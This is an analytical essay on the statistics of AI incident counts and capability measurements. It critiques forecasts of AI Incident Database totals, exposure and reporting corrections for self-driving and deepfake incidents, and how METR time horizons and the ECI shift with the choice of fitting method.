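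The Kosovo entries show how the same error could arise with AI incidents. Seven of the 15 are dated between 5 and 16 May 2026. A Hawkes model fitted to those dates would attribute the cluster to contagion, although the election on 7 June is a simpler explanation. Some contagion is plausible, since people copy scams and fake videos that work. But an election, a new image generator or an editor's search can produce clusters that look the same.

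Atherton's search also went backward in time, which the Hawkes process cannot represent. Reports around the 2026 election led him to incidents as far back as August 2025, so later events raised the recorded number of earlier ones. An analyst could instead use the dates when the AIID added each entry, but the model would then describe the editor's work.

The incident dates are also too imprecise for a model of how the rate rises and fades over days. Of the 144 dated entries in the August roundup, 18 fall on the first day of a month, compared with about five expected by chance. Most of those 18 dates are probably placeholders for an unknown day.

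An autoregressive count model needs only weekly or monthly totals. The expected count in its simplest form is μₜ = k + g × yₜ₋₁ + h × μₜ₋₁, where yₜ₋₁ is the previous period's actual count, so a busy month raises the expected count for the next one. The series can settle around a stable average only if g + h is below 1. Carallo and colleagues adapted the model to the change in a count from one period to the next, and found lasting patterns in the mean and variance of cyber threats. This type of model would be a more realistic choice for the AIID than a Hawkes process, though it would still have the problem of shared causes.

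### A forecast of 1,902 incidents

The most detailed published attempt to forecast AIID totals is a November 2025 study, which is also the source of the counts of 98, 149 and 215 used earlier. A small team began it at a forecasting hackathon. Its main model is a Poisson regression on yearly totals with a hinge at 2021. The team chose that year after noticing that the counts began to rise sharply around then.

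The team gives recent years more weight in the fit and uses a flexible curve, with a penalty that limits how much the trend can bend. It then removes any dips from the forecast. To estimate the total for an incomplete year, the team divides the count so far by the fraction of a year's incidents that had been recorded by the same month in earlier years. It switched this last step off for the backtests.

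The team simulated many possible futures to obtain a range of forecasts. They varied the fitted trend by resampling the model's past errors, and drew the growth of the counts from a negative binomial process to allow for overdispersion. The median forecast is 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030. The 90% prediction interval for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500.

A second model divides each total among seven types of risk. The largest in 2030 is misuse by malicious actors, with a median of 691 incidents, up from 83 in 2024. Misinformation rises from 40 to 419 and failures of AI systems themselves from 40 to 206. Some of the change comes from the method. Incidents of social, economic and environmental harm rise from 4 in 2024 to a forecast of 20 in 2025, probably because the model blends each type's estimated share with an equal share for all seven, which raises the shares of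 the smallest types. The forecasts for small categories are therefore weak evidence of which risks are growing.

As a test, the team forecast the yearly totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024, each from the data for earlier years. It compared the results with a naive baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent average growth.

| Year | Recorded | Hinge model | Miss | Baseline | Miss |
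|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 95 or 101 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 127.6 | 21.4 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 160.0 | 55.0 |

The hinge model's average miss was 15.7 incidents and the baseline's was 26.4. (The baseline's 2022 figures follow from that average.)

### How good is the evidence for it?

The baseline was closer in two of the three years. The hinge model's better average comes entirely from 2024. Over the first two years it missed by an average of 18 incidents, against about 12 for the baseline. The team argues that a model is most useful when growth speeds up, which is reasonable, since a baseline built on a three-year average will always lag behind fast growth. But that lag also makes the baseline easy to beat. A simple exponential would have been harder to beat, since it missed the 2024 total by 12 in the earlier backtest, almost the same as the hinge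 model.

The backtests also provide little evidence about the hinge. A slope change at 2021 has no effect on data that end in 2021, so the 2022 forecast could not have used it. The 2023 forecast had one year of data after the hinge, and the 2024 forecast had two. The team chose 2021 after seeing the later rise, which a forecaster in early 2022 could not have seen.

The 2023 miss is too large for the Poisson distribution. With 120 incidents expected, the standard deviation is about 11, so the recorded 149 was about 2.6 standard deviations above the forecast. If the Poisson forecast were correct, a count that high would occur less than one time in 100. Either the trend was wrong or the counts are overdispersed. A negative binomial model with α of about 0.05 would make a miss of 29 ordinary. But all three forecasts were too low, so the trend may not have been steep enough.

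The team did allow for overdispersion in its simulations, but it set the width of the intervals using the same three years it then used to judge them. With an uncertainty factor of around 0.60, the 2023 count fell outside the interval. The team chose 0.686, which put all three counts inside, and described the intervals as well calibrated and slightly conservative. Three years are too few to support that description, because even untuned intervals that contain the true count only 60% of the time would cover all three years about one time in five.

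The interval for 2030 is probably much too narrow, since uncertainty should grow the further ahead a model forecasts. The team gives the average relative width of the one-year-ahead backtest intervals as 1.68. If that means relative to the forecast, those intervals were wider than the forecasts, while the 2030 interval is only 0.66 times as wide as its median.

The interval leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. The median path grows by about 45% a year from 2025 to 2030, so despite its many parts the model behaves like a plain exponential. The straight line fitted the totals for 2022 to 2024 about as well as an exponential did, but it reaches only 557 in 2030, far below the bottom of the interval. The team acknowledges that it assumed indefinite growth, and says incidents would probably level off once AI use stops spreading.

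The headline result, that incidents could rise to 6 to 11 times their present level by 2030, contains a more obvious mistake. The study divides 1,250 and 2,500 by 215, which it calls the 2025 figure, but 215 is its total for 2024. Its own median for 2025 is 302, which gives about 4 to 8 times. A figure of 215 for 2025 should have looked doubtful from the database itself, which had already passed its 2024 total by October 2025, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*.

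### What the later counts show

Stanford HAI put the AIID total for 2025 at 362. The forecast of 302 was 60 too low, or about 3.5 Poisson standard deviations. All four forecasts so far have been below the recorded count.

The comparison is inexact because the study used 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 233. Late additions to the database can't explain the difference, because the Stanford figure is both earlier and higher. More likely, the study joined the AIID to a separate list of risk labels and lost entries that did not yet have a label. If so, its count for the most recent year was too low, and so was its growth rate. The rise from 149 to 215 is 44%, and the rise from 149 to 233 is 56%. If each rate continued from its 2024 total, there would be about 1,940 incidents in 2030 at the first rate and about 3,400 at the second,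 so 18 missing entries in one year could change the forecast by nearly 1,500.

Totals for past years also keep growing because the AIID continually updates its counts. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* both warn of this. The August roundup has 148 entries, 41 of them dated 2025. The Stanford count predates these additions, so the 2025 total is probably now above 400, about a third more than the study forecast.

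Late additions to the database also affect backtests. The study's forecast for 2022 used totals for 2021 and earlier as they stood in 2025, including incidents that editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found years later. A forecaster in January 2022 would have had lower totals. The AIID's *Apps and Summaries* advises users not to treat the database as a static product, and lists a page on the delay between each incident and its first report. Weekly snapshots of the database go back to March 2021, and the team proposes using them to correct recent totals. The snapshots would also allow a stricter backtest, in which each forecast uses only the entries that existed at the time.

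It is too early to judge the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. By the end of July, the AIID had logged between 120 and about 190 incidents dated 2026. It added roughly 210 more entries by mid-November. If 2026 incidents make up the same share of these as of the entries added from May to July, the total by mid-November was roughly 250 to 320. Six weeks of the year remained, and late additions will continue well into 2027, so the total could still reach 438.

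A final count near 438 would still be weak support for the model. The 2025 total was about 400, so the count would have grown by less than 10%, while the model assumed 45%. The forecast would be right only because a starting point that was too low offset a growth rate that was too high.

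## Do more recorded incidents mean more harm per use?

Even a perfect forecast of the AIID's total for 2030 would not show whether a typical use of AI was becoming more or less dangerous, because the total also depends on how much people use AI and how much of the harm gets recorded.

### Three factors behind one count

The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three factors:

μ = E × r × p

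E is exposure, or how much people use a system, measured for example in miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate r is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and p is the probability that a database records such an event. Doubling any one of the three has the same effect on the number of recorded incidents.

| Case | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Expected count |
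|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 10 |
| Twice the use | 20 million | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice the harm per use | 10 million | 40 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice the share recorded | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |

The last three cases all assign the same probability to any given count, so their likelihoods are equal and even a longer series of counts could not distinguish them. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) describes the same problem for tuberculosis in Brazil. If true cases follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each has probability π of being recorded, the recorded cases follow a Poisson distribution with mean πλ. The recorded counts can identify πλ, but separating π from λ requires outside information, either some counts known to be complete or a prior estimate of π. For Brazil, separate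 studies had estimated that 84% to 91% of cases were detected between 2012 and 2014. No comparable estimate exists for AI incidents in general.

An unknown recording probability matters less if it stays constant. If the count grows by 50% while use doubles, the harm rate has fallen by a quarter, whether the database records 5% of events or 50%. But the probability has probably changed. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the AIID's lead editor attributes part of the rise in the database's counts to closer media scrutiny. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, draws its largest block of entries from a single research site and warns that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail.

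### Correcting for use, delay and attention

Analysts have a separate correction for each of three distortions. The first is an exposure offset, which adds the logarithm of use to a regression:

ln μ = ln E + a + bt

The offset has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that doubling use doubles the expected count. The slope b then describes growth in incidents per unit of use. Any error in the growth of E carries over fully to the estimated growth of the rate.

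Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay. Suppose a database normally receives 40% of its incidents within a month. If it has 8 incidents for last month, the estimated eventual total is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so a typical Poisson error of about 3 in the recorded count becomes about 7 in the estimate. Nowcasting does not correct for incidents that nobody ever reports.

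The third correction adds a measure of media attention, such as the number of internet searches for a topic, as a covariate (an additional explanatory variable). Analysts then attribute any variation in recorded incidents that tracks attention to reporting. But serious harm also attracts attention, so the adjustment can remove some of the real change in harm it is meant to reveal. Stoner and colleagues found that they could not use their model to determine whether a covariate affected the events or the reporting, so the analyst has to decide.

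### Chatbots and a broader usage index

Mengesha and colleagues estimated enough to separate all three factors in one case, US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the estimated number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure therefore tripled, the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33% (a factor of 0.56), and entries per harmful conversation rose about 3.6 times. Entries rose sixfold (3 × 0.56 × 3.6) even though the average conversation became safer.

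The estimated improvement depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot. After they allowed for uncertainty, their simulation gave a 59% probability that harm per use had fallen while use rose, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining 32% was too close to classify.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares broader indexes of incidents and usage. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the co-authors include insurers and staff of AI developers. The incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about 20%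 of its starting value. Leaving out any one series changes that figure to between 11% and 31%.

Trout and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. They also suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI failures become routine. If the share of incidents recorded had dropped to a fifth in two years, that alone would explain the whole decline. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds like this, which show how much of a trend unreported incidents could explain. Removing one series at a time does not test for a bias that several series share.

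The trend also depends on the denominator. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025, though more investment in detection may have kept that rate from falling further.

### Self-driving cars, where a second record exists

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied all three corrections and compared the result with an independent record. One team member works for the organisation that runs the AIID. They sorted each type of incident into one of six phases, an idea borrowed from epidemic surveillance: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

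The AIID supplied 75 autonomous vehicle incidents over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four, and 57% had none. Reports came an average of 170 days after the event, but the fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Nowcasting is of little use with such sparse data, because a month with no recorded incidents stays at zero whatever fraction it is divided by.

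How incidents are dated matters more. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents trended upward by about 44% every 37 months when counted by the date they happened, but downward when counted by the date they were reported.

Abraham and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the system is in one of several unobserved states each month. Each state has its own typical count, scatter and fixed probabilities of moving to each of the other states. Fitting the model gives estimates of these quantities and of how probable each state was in each month. They used bell curves for the counts and chose six states to match the six phases. But the monthly counts took only five values, from 0 to 4, so the bell curves narrowed to spikes at those whole numbers and the states became little more than labels for the counts. They acknowledge that the fit was degenerate and suggest a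 Poisson version for future work.

The phases came from simpler rules, based on how far a month's count was from the average and whether the three-month trend was rising. Sparse counts are a problem here too, because a single incident puts a month about 0.4 standard deviations above the average. In the team's sensitivity analysis, 30% of months are endemic and unmitigated if the threshold is below 0.5 standard deviations, and 10% if it is 0.5. The paper states a threshold of 0.3 but reports 10%.

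California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues applied their rules to those collisions and checked whether each month received the same phase as in the AIID series. The labels agreed in 15.3% of months. If each method had assigned its phases at random, in the same proportions as before, they would have agreed in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

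κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the AIID labels contained almost no information about California's phases.

Part of that result follows from the design. The AIID labels put 46 of the 85 months compared in "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appears in the California series, so those months could not match. The labels agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. If California's phases were as common in those 39 months as overall, kappa for those months would be about 0.15, which is still poor. The AIID series also includes Tesla's driver-assistance systems and crashes outside California, so the two records partly cover different vehicles. A smaller problem is that the stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, contains 74 months, not 85.

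Recorded incidents were most clearly misleading in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its cars then drove far less, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But average incident levels in the AIID were higher over the next six months than before, because increased news coverage made incidents more likely to be recorded.

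California's mileage reports made it possible to calculate incidents per mile for December 2020 to November 2024. There were 39 AIID incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. Monthly counts were nearly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, not growing risk, explains the incident numbers. But the p-value for the decline is 0.274, which implies a 95% interval from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a rise of about 0.019, so the data do not rule out a rising rate.

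### Deepfakes, where no second record exists

The AIID had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Reports since 2021 had a median delay of one day, and 97.7% arrived within four months, so nowcasting changed only the last four months of the series.

Exposure was much harder to measure. Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars reflect interest in a tool rather than how often people use it, and the index leaves out deepfakes made with commercial services. To correct for media attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake". An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the approximate 95% interval runs from 15% fewer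 to more than four times as many, so the size of the media correction is largely a guess.

The team put these variables into a negative binomial regression with a trend that could bend upwards. They defined excess risk as the logarithm of the actual count minus the logarithm of the predicted count. They then used an algorithm called PELT to find changepoints, the dates when the average level shifts. PELT divides the series into segments with constant averages and adds a penalty for each extra segment to avoid splitting the data endlessly. The main changepoint was March 2022. Over the following 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean, and the team concluded that deepfake fraud and abuse had become endemic.

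The method does not establish a lasting rise in harm per use. The standardised measure is constructed to average zero over the whole series, so a long stretch of low values must be balanced by high values elsewhere. The regression also removed a rising trend before PELT was applied. A changepoint in the remaining data shows only that incidents departed from a smooth curve.

The March 2022 changepoint date is also uncertain. It moves to February 2022 if stars lose half their weight every 6 or 12 months instead of the original 24, and one of the paper's checks gives September 2021 even with 24 months. With a smaller penalty, PELT finds five segments, and excess risk does not rise clearly above its average until January 2023. The paper links the March 2022 changepoint to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix dates Roop's viral success to 2023.

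Deepfake incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, in the last of the five segments, from February to September 2025. Excess risk had nevertheless fallen back almost to its average, because the star index had grown so much. Incident counts can therefore reach a record while the rate per unit of exposure is ordinary, though the rate here is reliable only to the extent that stars measure exposure well.

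Some of the policy findings depend on very few events. Abraham and colleagues credit a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 with a statistically significant fall in risk. They compared the three months before and after the change, when the AIID was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the whole comparison probably involved about two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with Abraham and colleagues' paper, were more cautious and put deepfake scams in their "unclassifiable" category. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported.

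### Three forecasts from the same deepfake counts

Abraham and colleagues went back to the monthly counts, corrected only for delay, to make their forecasts. Their first model was ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors. The three numbers in ARIMA(1,1,1) mean that the model uses one past value, works with the change from month to month instead of the level, and uses one past error. They compared eight versions by AIC.

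| Version | AIC | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 500.65 | 0 |
| ARIMA(2,1,1) | 502.46 | 1.81 |
| ARIMA(1,1,2) | 502.49 | 1.84 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) | 503.28 | 2.63 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) | 503.79 | 3.14 |
| ARIMA(0,1,2) | 504.13 | 3.48 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 504.73 | 4.08 |
| ARIMA(2,1,0) | 505.71 | 5.06 |

By the usual rule of thumb, three versions have substantial support and none of the eight is ruled out. The table compares only versions of ARIMA. It leaves out the team's other two models, Prophet and Gaussian process regression, whose forecasts for the next 12 months were very different.

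| Model | Incidents a month | 95% interval | What happens to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Levels off |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Continues to rise |
| Gaussian process regression | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | Falls back |

Prophet, a forecasting tool developed at Facebook, fits a trend of joined straight lines and extends the last one, so a recent rise continues in the forecast unless the analyst limits it. The ARIMA model has no built-in slope, so the effect of recent changes fades and the forecast settles at a constant level.

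Gaussian process regression assumes that counts close together in time are similar and that the similarity fades as the gap between them grows, here over about 24 months. As the forecast extends past the end of the data, the recent counts influence it less and it drifts back towards a level set in advance. The forecast of 2.6 incidents a month is close to the average of 2.9 for the whole series, which includes five years with hardly any incidents.

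Prophet's interval starts at 12 and the Gaussian process interval ends at 6, so at most one of them can contain the true average. The 95% coverage stated for each interval assumes that its model is correct. The paper averages the three forecasts to get 9.3 a month and advises planning for several scenarios. It also gives the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts as 46.7% of the highest, but the gap calculated from the table is 84%.

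Later data seem to favour growth. The AIID added 466 entries between August 2025 and July 2026. If about half involved generated video, voices or images, as in the database as a whole, that would be about 19 a month, which is closest to Prophet's forecast. This comparison is rough because the category is broader than deepfakes and some of the entries describe earlier events.

### Who would check the experts?

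Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot determine phases from incident databases alone and that experts must interpret the results. In their conference abstract, they claim that expert reading recovered phase boundaries for autonomous vehicles that the statistics had missed. They read the AIID reports themselves rather than convening a panel. After excluding Tesla vehicles and incidents outside California, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the expansion marked by a Cruise crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

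The first date falls before the period covered by the comparison. California's changepoints nearest the other two dates are December 2021 and August 2023, which are six months and two months away. PELT, using only the AIID counts, matched two of California's five changepoints to the month. The experts may have picked the more important events, but their dates matched California's no better than PELT's did, even though they knew the history of the industry in advance.

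A more basic problem is that they assumed companies would seldom let their cars become less safe, and therefore attributed changes in incidents to changes in miles driven. That assumption fixes the harm rate, which is the quantity in question. The paper acknowledges that the exercise found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Mengesha and colleagues rank expert estimates below direct measurement and combinations of partial sources, and recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

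Expert judgement may still be better than the software, but it needs a fair test. Several experts could read the AIID reports separately, without seeing California's data, and label each month. Kappa would measure how far they agreed with one another and with the state's record, with the software's labels as a baseline. Because experts remember famous crashes, it would be better to have them give probabilities for the next six months and score these later, for example with the Brier score.

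Researchers could check experts' estimates of the recording probability by comparing overlapping sources. Suppose one database lists 100 incidents, another lists 60, and 30 appear in both. The first contains half of the second's incidents, so if the two collect incidents independently, it probably contains about half of all incidents, which suggests a true total of about 200. AI incident databases rely on much of the same news coverage, so they overlap more than independent sources would, and this method would overestimate their coverage. Reports from hospitals, insurers or company logs would make a better second source. Researchers have estimated coverage in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that US aviation authorities received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial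 aircraft, with at least ten other systems adding to the main one.

### Which reporting duties could supply a denominator?

California's rules for autonomous vehicles come closest to requiring the data needed to calculate a rate. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced wider collision reporting and mandatory mileage reporting. The DMV requires mileage data for both testing and commercial deployment, and counted more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 28 April 2026 as the adoption date and lists the rules as in force from 1 July, when the emergency-response provisions took effect. If the same companies report both collisions and miles, the two figures at least cover the same vehicles.

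Reporting laws for other kinds of AI mainly require reports of incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). It applies to high-risk systems, and the duties for those systems will not start until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, sends some providers' reports to that office instead of through national authorities. A single recipient should make it easier to count incidents consistently, if the office publishes any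 totals.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the law's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, leave out many moderately severe events. New York's version, which starts in 2027, uses the same definition of an incident. A record of events this rare would have even more months with no incidents than the AIID's record of self-driving cars.

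The EU's Digital Services Act may offer a quicker route. Trout and colleagues took counts of user complaints and moderation actions from the reports OpenAI publishes under the act, but had to get the number of ChatGPT messages from Epoch AI. If companies published message or session totals for the same country and period, analysts could calculate a rate without a proxy such as GitHub stars. They would still need regular audits of a fixed sample of conversations to tell whether a change in the rate came from the AI or from the company's efforts to detect harm.

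## How far do capability measurements depend on the model used to compute them?

Capability scores avoid the reporting problems of incident counts because researchers run the tests themselves. But every time horizon and ECI score is estimated by fitting a statistical model to test results, so a different statistical model can move the points on a growth curve even when the test results stay the same.

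### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled human about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. In a research note of March 2026, METR set out the logistic model that turns these results into a time horizon. The probability p that an AI model completes a task of length t is

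p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates two parameters for each AI model separately, by maximum likelihood. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length t at which the success probability p is one half. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and a slope of β = 0.6, the second factor is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With a slope of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

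The 80% horizon therefore depends on the whole fitted curve and is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note, METR warned that an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it usually fails, because extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve. The task suite is far too small to measure a 99% horizon, which METR estimated would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. That estimate agrees with the 3/n bound, by which 300 passes without a failure limit the failure rate only to 1%.

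### Item response models and the ECI

METR's curve is closely related to the item response models used in educational testing. A raw exam mark depends on how hard the questions were, so these models estimate an ability C for every student and a difficulty D for every question at the same time. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is the slope, and a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. METR's model has the same form, but instead of estimating a task's difficulty, it uses the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. This gives the result a familiar unit, hours of human work, but it also means the model treats any two tasks of the same length as equally hard.

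The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The "students" are 179 AI models and the "questions" are 38 whole benchmarks, with a model's percentage score on a benchmark in place of p. The dataset has 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Two AI models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if a third took both tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. On the first, AI model X scores 50% and Y scores 73%, which puts Y one unit above X. On the second, harder test, Y scores 50% and Z scores 73%, so Z is one unit above Y. Z is then two units above X, and the statistical model predicts that Z would score 88% on the first test.

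The data don't fix a zero or a unit for this scale. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI rescales the results for the published index.

On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. To make these scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a line that converts them to METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the AI models with both measures, and tested it on the rest. For a score of C, the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. The high R² of 0.85 is partly to be expected, since both measures rise steadily from older AI models to newer ones.

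A single score also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude's scores relative to Google's. A benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly every AI model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks.

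### Other curves through the same results

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on β², which made every curve too shallow. A strong AI model passes most of the suite, so a shallower curve through its high success rates reaches 50% at a longer task length. For weak AI models, a shallower curve tends to reach 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake therefore raised the newest horizons and lowered some of the oldest, which exaggerated growth. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

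The correct maximum likelihood fit also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on very easy tasks. With a 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts a failure rate on one-minute tasks of about 2% if the slope is 0.6 and about 0.14% if the slope is 1. AI models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the likelihood drops sharply when a failure occurs that had a very low predicted probability. Maximizing the likelihood therefore produces a shallow slope.

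As a test, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR then tried about ten other methods. One caps the success rate at 99.5%, so a failure on an easy task is less surprising. Others replace the logistic curve with one that falls more gradually, or minimise squared error, which gives less weight to a surprising failure. Several fit no curve and instead average the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Estimates for most other AI models varied less, because their horizons are further from the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

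METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each AI model's results on it. A logistic curve with one common slope for all AI models predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. With the common slope, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 8.4 hours, 30% below METR's headline figure.

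Nguyen and Fithian also found that the common slope did better, on 11 of their 12 measures. Their predictions improved on all 12 when they let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. On this curve, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so the same proportional gain in time horizon reflects a smaller gain in ability in that range than elsewhere. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new success curves nearly coincide, so the flexible curve does little to resolve how capable they are.

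Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether repeated attempts at the same task are independent. If they were, an AI model would either pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so repeating a task adds much less information than adding a new one.

### Which tasks, and how long do they take?

METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. To estimate its effect, METR repeatedly redraws task families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the resulting 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

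A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR has published 34 of the tasks, about 15% of the suite. Excluding them changes most AI models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from five research engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which its predecessor had failed every time.

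Training on published tasks could produce that pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of the same type. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The task lengths are uncertain as well. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate. It found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the longest listed lengths are more likely to be overestimates. An AI model that completes a task listed at 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours, even if the task really takes 8.

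METR estimated the size of this bias by adding more noise to the task lengths and refitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise variance raised the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.56 on average. Dividing by that factor should roughly remove the effect of the existing noise, lowering the estimate from 12 hours to 7.6. The correction is imprecise because the added noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

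The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. The first column of figures is worked back from METR's corrected values and percentage changes.

| Curve | As fitted | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

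The correction brings the curves much closer together, so part of the gap between them probably came from noise in the task lengths. The estimates still depend on the choice of tasks. With only private tasks, every corrected estimate is less than half the headline figure, though just inside METR's interval.

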